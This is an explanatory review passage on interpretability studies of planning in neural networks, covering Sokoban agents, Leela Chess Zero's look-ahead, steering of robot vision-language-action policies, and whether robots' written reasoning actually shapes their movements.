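Because trained habits can look very much like planning, tests of behaviour rarely distinguish the two. Some researchers have therefore looked for plans inside the networks themselves. They began with puzzles and board games, where the rules are exact and it is clear what a good plan would look like.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The usual research version has four boxes and four targets. A program generates the levels at random, so a network cannot get far by memorising solutions.

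Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network's recurrent memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and small filters pass information between neighbouring squares. The main version has three such layers and updates them three times before each move. Each update is called a tick.

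After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. An agent designed to simulate possible futures with a learned model solved 84%. The network was trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues explicitly took a behaviourist approach. They asked whether the network had the abilities expected of a planner, such as coping with new situations and making good use of extra time. To test its use of extra time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so the network received no new information, but its memory kept updating. On levels of medium difficulty, the extra time raised the success rate by about 5%. A simpler network, with an LSTM memory that was not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

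The improvement when the agent waits suggests that the network was still computing its response, since a stored response would not get better with time. Another possible explanation is that the network's memory is blank when a level begins and needs a few updates to settle. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions, which settling alone would not obviously predict. On some levels, the agent without extra time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. But the benefit of waiting did not depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, so if the network searches, it probably does so differently from A*.

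### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. They looked for all three inside an agent of the same design, whose memory holds 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers.

Bush and colleagues first had to guess what a Sokoban plan would consist of, and chose two concepts. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could only assign them after the agent had finished the level.

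They then trained probes to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers that the network holds for it. For each label, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then selects the label with the highest total. Each probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself. The team trained the probes on 3,000 runs of the game and tested them on another 1,000.

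Simple accuracy would have been a misleading score, because the agent never returns to most squares. The team used the macro F1 score instead. For each label, it combines precision *P* (how often the probe is right when it uses the label) with recall *R* (how many of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The macro score is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. If 80% of squares were labeled "never", a probe that always gave this answer would be 80% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.89 for "never" and zero for the other four labels, so its macro score would be about 0.18.

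A high score would mean little if a probe could predict the future from the board alone, so the team also trained baseline probes that received only the board's contents. The probes that read the network's memory scored far higher for both concepts, in all three layers. When the probes could also read the eight surrounding squares, the baseline probes improved considerably but the memory probes hardly did. The network apparently stores its predictions about a square at the matching place in its memory.

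The board-only probe is a weak baseline, because working out a route takes several steps of computation and a linear probe can perform only one. The comparison therefore shows that the network has already worked out a route, but it doesn't show how, or whether the agent uses it.

### How the plans form and change

The labels for all the squares together make a map of arrows, which usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues read the map after every tick. They saw routes, often several at once, grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, a process computer scientists call bidirectional search.

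The maps also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating routes. In one level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only target one of them could reach. Two ticks later, the arrows led the other box to a different target. In other levels, the arrows first led a box through a corridor where the agent could not have pushed it, because the agent could not get behind the box. The arrows then switched to a longer route.

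The team also changed levels while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network formed another. When the team removed a wall to open a shortcut, the results were mixed. In two of the five published examples, the network kept the longer route. The team suspects that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

Most of this evidence consists of selected examples, so evaluation is the least well supported of the three conditions, though two measurements add support. When the team held the agent still for five steps, the maps predicted its later behaviour more accurately with each tick, on average over 1,000 runs. The team also built levels with a trap, in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor for good.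 The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two extra steps to do so at ten squares and three at fourteen.

A search that works backwards from the far end would need more time for a longer corridor. A longer corridor could also take more time because the filters mainly connect neighbouring squares, which delays the effect of anything far away. But the probes also showed a route for the agent spreading along the corridor. Once this route reached the entrance, the arrows changed so that the agent pushed the first box out of the way.

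In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced the process to individual parts of a network of the same family by examining its filters, or kernels, and following its activity over time. Path channels are parts of the network's memory that represent planned routes, and plan extension kernels are filters that lengthen these routes. The network can also backtrack when a route doesn't work. This account makes the search interpretation more credible because it explains how ordinary network parts could carry out a search and doesn't depend on how somebody reads a map of arrows.

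### Redirecting the agent

To find out whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues changed it and watched what the agent did. To make the network represent label *k* at a particular square, they added the probe's own weights to the memory there. The probe's total for that label then becomes

*w*ₖ · (*g* + *w*ₖ) = *w*ₖ · *g* + |*w*ₖ|²

which is always higher than before. A change in the probe's reading at that square is therefore guaranteed and proves nothing. Only the agent's behaviour can show whether the network uses the label.

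The team designed 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route. The intervention wrote "never" on the squares of the short route at every step. It also wrote the direction of the long route at the start of that route until the agent had begun to follow it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the team added random weights of similar overall size.

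| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights show how much an intervention can achieve through side effects alone. In most cases, they sent the agent or the box the long way about 30% of the time, though results varied widely between random sets. The probe weights had a much larger effect, except on the box's route in the first layer, where they outperformed the random weights by about 25 percentage points.

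The maps from the altered runs show new arrows on squares that the team had not touched, so the network seems to have built the rest of the new route itself. Writing "never" on the short route may still work like an invisible wall, which would divert even an agent that merely reacts. The intervention was less successful without this part, especially for the agent's own path.

The trap levels provide stronger evidence because the intervention made the agent play better in them. The agent solved none of a set of 200 such levels without extra time. When the team wrote in the missing part of the plan, such as an arrow leading into the corridor, the agent could solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Disturbing a network is much more likely to make it take a detour than to help it avoid a trap. The intervention was less successful when its weights were scaled up too far.

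### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a much stronger player, Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible games. The team removed the search program and examined only the network that proposes moves, which processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers.

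The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to be enough to solve them. They then looked inside the network for traces of the third move, which the player makes after the opponent's reply.

In the first test, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move. They ran the network on both boards and copied its activity for a single square from the altered board into the run on the original. If this changes the network's answer, the answer must have depended on the activity for that square. For the square where the third move would land, the average effect in layer 10 was large enough to reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Among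 the squares with no special role, the largest average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. They set the one number that controls this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the probability of the correct move from, for example, 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

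This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. It is less certain that the network plans, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varied greatly between positions.

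Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirmed the look-ahead but found that it does not always decide the move. They fed each layer's activity directly into the network's output stage to see which move it would have produced at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the full network produced another. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead had not failed.

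The network tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with quiet ones. When Sandmann and colleagues steered its activity away from a preference for safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network rated its winning chances higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The network can therefore work out a good continuation and still base its move mainly on something else. Similarly, the plan a probe reads from a robot's policy may not be the one that controls its fingers.

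### Steering robot policies

In Sokoban and chess, a researcher can look for a planned move at the square it concerns. A robot's movements are continuous and have no natural units like squares, but researchers have begun to apply the same methods to vision-language-action models, the large policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movement.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon and colleagues (2025) translated parts of a policy's internal activity into the vocabulary of the language model it was built from. They found groups associated with meanings such as speed and direction. Adding to this activity while the policy was running changed the robot's movement without further training, so the information affects behaviour, as in Sokoban. But an internal signal for speed can describe the robot's current movement, and a thermostat-like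 controller could have one too.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) applies linear probes to the internal activity of pi0.5 to monitor the robot while it works. An estimate of task progress is useful for catching failures, but a policy could get it from the current image, for example from how full a box is, without representing any future movement.

Information that looks complete to a researcher may also lack what the robot needs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), Grant and colleagues studied five of these policies and averaged their internal activity over the parts of the input. The averages still allowed an accurate reconstruction by the usual measure, but they had lost information essential for the actions.

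### Robots that write out their plans

Some robot policies generate a short description of the scene and the next step before the robot moves. This looks like the easiest kind of plan to study, because people can read the text and edit it to see whether the robot moves differently.

The approach goes back to a policy by Zawalski and colleagues that reasons in text, which they called an embodied chain of thought. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting this text once per attempt, based on human feedback, raised the policy's success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%, so changes to the text evidently improved how that policy moved.

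Trinh and colleagues ran a more controlled test on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes new text before every ten simulated steps. They used the LIBERO-Goal tasks, where the same objects are always on the table and only the words determine what the robot should do. They could replace object names in both the instruction and the robot's text, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They tried each combination 600 times.

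| Instruction | Robot's own text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the main test. The instruction is equally wrong in both, so the 47.8-percentage-point difference comes from the text. All ten tasks changed in the same direction. The team had predicted in writing that a correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the remaining gap was 38 points. The instruction apparently still has some influence of its own, though its conflict with the text may also have impaired the policy's performance.

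In the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, where the scene reveals more of what to do, wrong names in the robot's text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same policy. They ran 100 attempts with the robot's original text, then repeated them with the text changed or removed. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts with the original text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. It also succeeded in 91% when they reversed the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release". None of these differences is statistically significant.

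Removing the text altered the gripper command in 18.6% of the affected action sequences, and gibberish altered it in 22.2%. But the motion did not shift towards what the new text described. In normal operation, the fingers moved in the stated direction after only 9.0% of the statements about grasping or releasing, moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and hardly moved after the rest. The lack of movement may be harmless, since an arm on its way to an object has no reason to close its fingers yet, but this is less likely to explain movement in the wrong direction.

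The two studies conflict less than they seem. Trinh and colleagues found a large effect mainly where the words alone identify the goal. Averaged over all four groups of tasks, wrong names lowered performance by about 8 points, which is close to the smallest effect detectable in 100 attempts. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the policy could still get the goal from it. They interpret Trinh and colleagues' results as showing that the policy responds to the objects named in its text but not to the order of the steps. If so, the text works more like one of the subgoals that OpenAI's hand receives from its solver than like a plan, because it specifies what to act on and the policy's trained reactions determine the rest.

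Training may determine how closely text and movement are connected. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a policy that had learned its texts only by imitation gained nothing from them when the physical conditions changed. Its success rate fell by 32.0 points, compared with 31.6 for a version without texts. They therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the text and actions together when the task succeeded. Karnik and colleagues tested the policy with this additional training and still found only a loose connection. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and its movements a "faithfulness gap", and its method selects the possible actions that follow the text.

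The text had more influence in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy. In one example, the policy wrote that it should accelerate towards a yellow left-turn arrow because the light for traffic going straight on was green. When Karnik and colleagues substituted a text about the yellow arrow, the predicted path changed and the car slowed towards a stop. They then used a second network to guide the wording as the policy wrote. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The guided policy also wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, so part of the benefit may come from more cautious driving in general.

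Text that influences a policy's actions meets only part of the definition of planning. A sentence such as "decelerate to a stop" states an intention and perhaps a reason for it, but it doesn't show that the policy predicted and compared the results of stopping and driving on. A policy whose text doesn't affect its actions could still plan in its internal activity, as the Sokoban agent does without writing anything.

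### Looking inside a cube-solving hand

None of these studies examined a hand that turns a cube. Neither Akkaya and colleagues' memory probes nor FINGR's predictions show whether a network contains a sequence of future finger movements that it can revise.

Even a single subgoal would leave room for such a series, since one face rotation takes OpenAI's hand nearly 150 commands. An experimenter could train a probe to predict which finger will leave the cube next, as Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the next push. The baseline would need recent sensor readings as well as present ones, because once a finger has started to lift, its movement already shows where it will be next.

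If the probe did much better than the baseline, a researcher could use its weights to write "the thumb leaves next" into the policy's memory. If the thumb then only let go, that would show that the signal controls the thumb. If the other fingers tightened their grip first, the signal would look more like part of a plan, although a practised habit could produce the same sequence.

Extra time is harder to use as a test. On a real hand, gravity keeps acting while the policy waits. In simulation, an experimenter could freeze the cube and fingers while the memory keeps updating, but the policy was never trained under those conditions and might behave oddly. Its memory is also an ordinary LSTM without a spatial layout, like that of the Sokoban network that did not benefit from waiting. This is only weak evidence against planning in the hand, because such LSTMs were also much worse at Sokoban in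 general.

To look for evaluation, a researcher could disable a finger in simulation just before the policy would use it, and give the policy enough information to detect the fault. In Sokoban, the arrows moved to a new route when a wall blocked the old one. The closest equivalent in the hand would be a probe reading that switched from the disabled finger to a working one before either finger moved.
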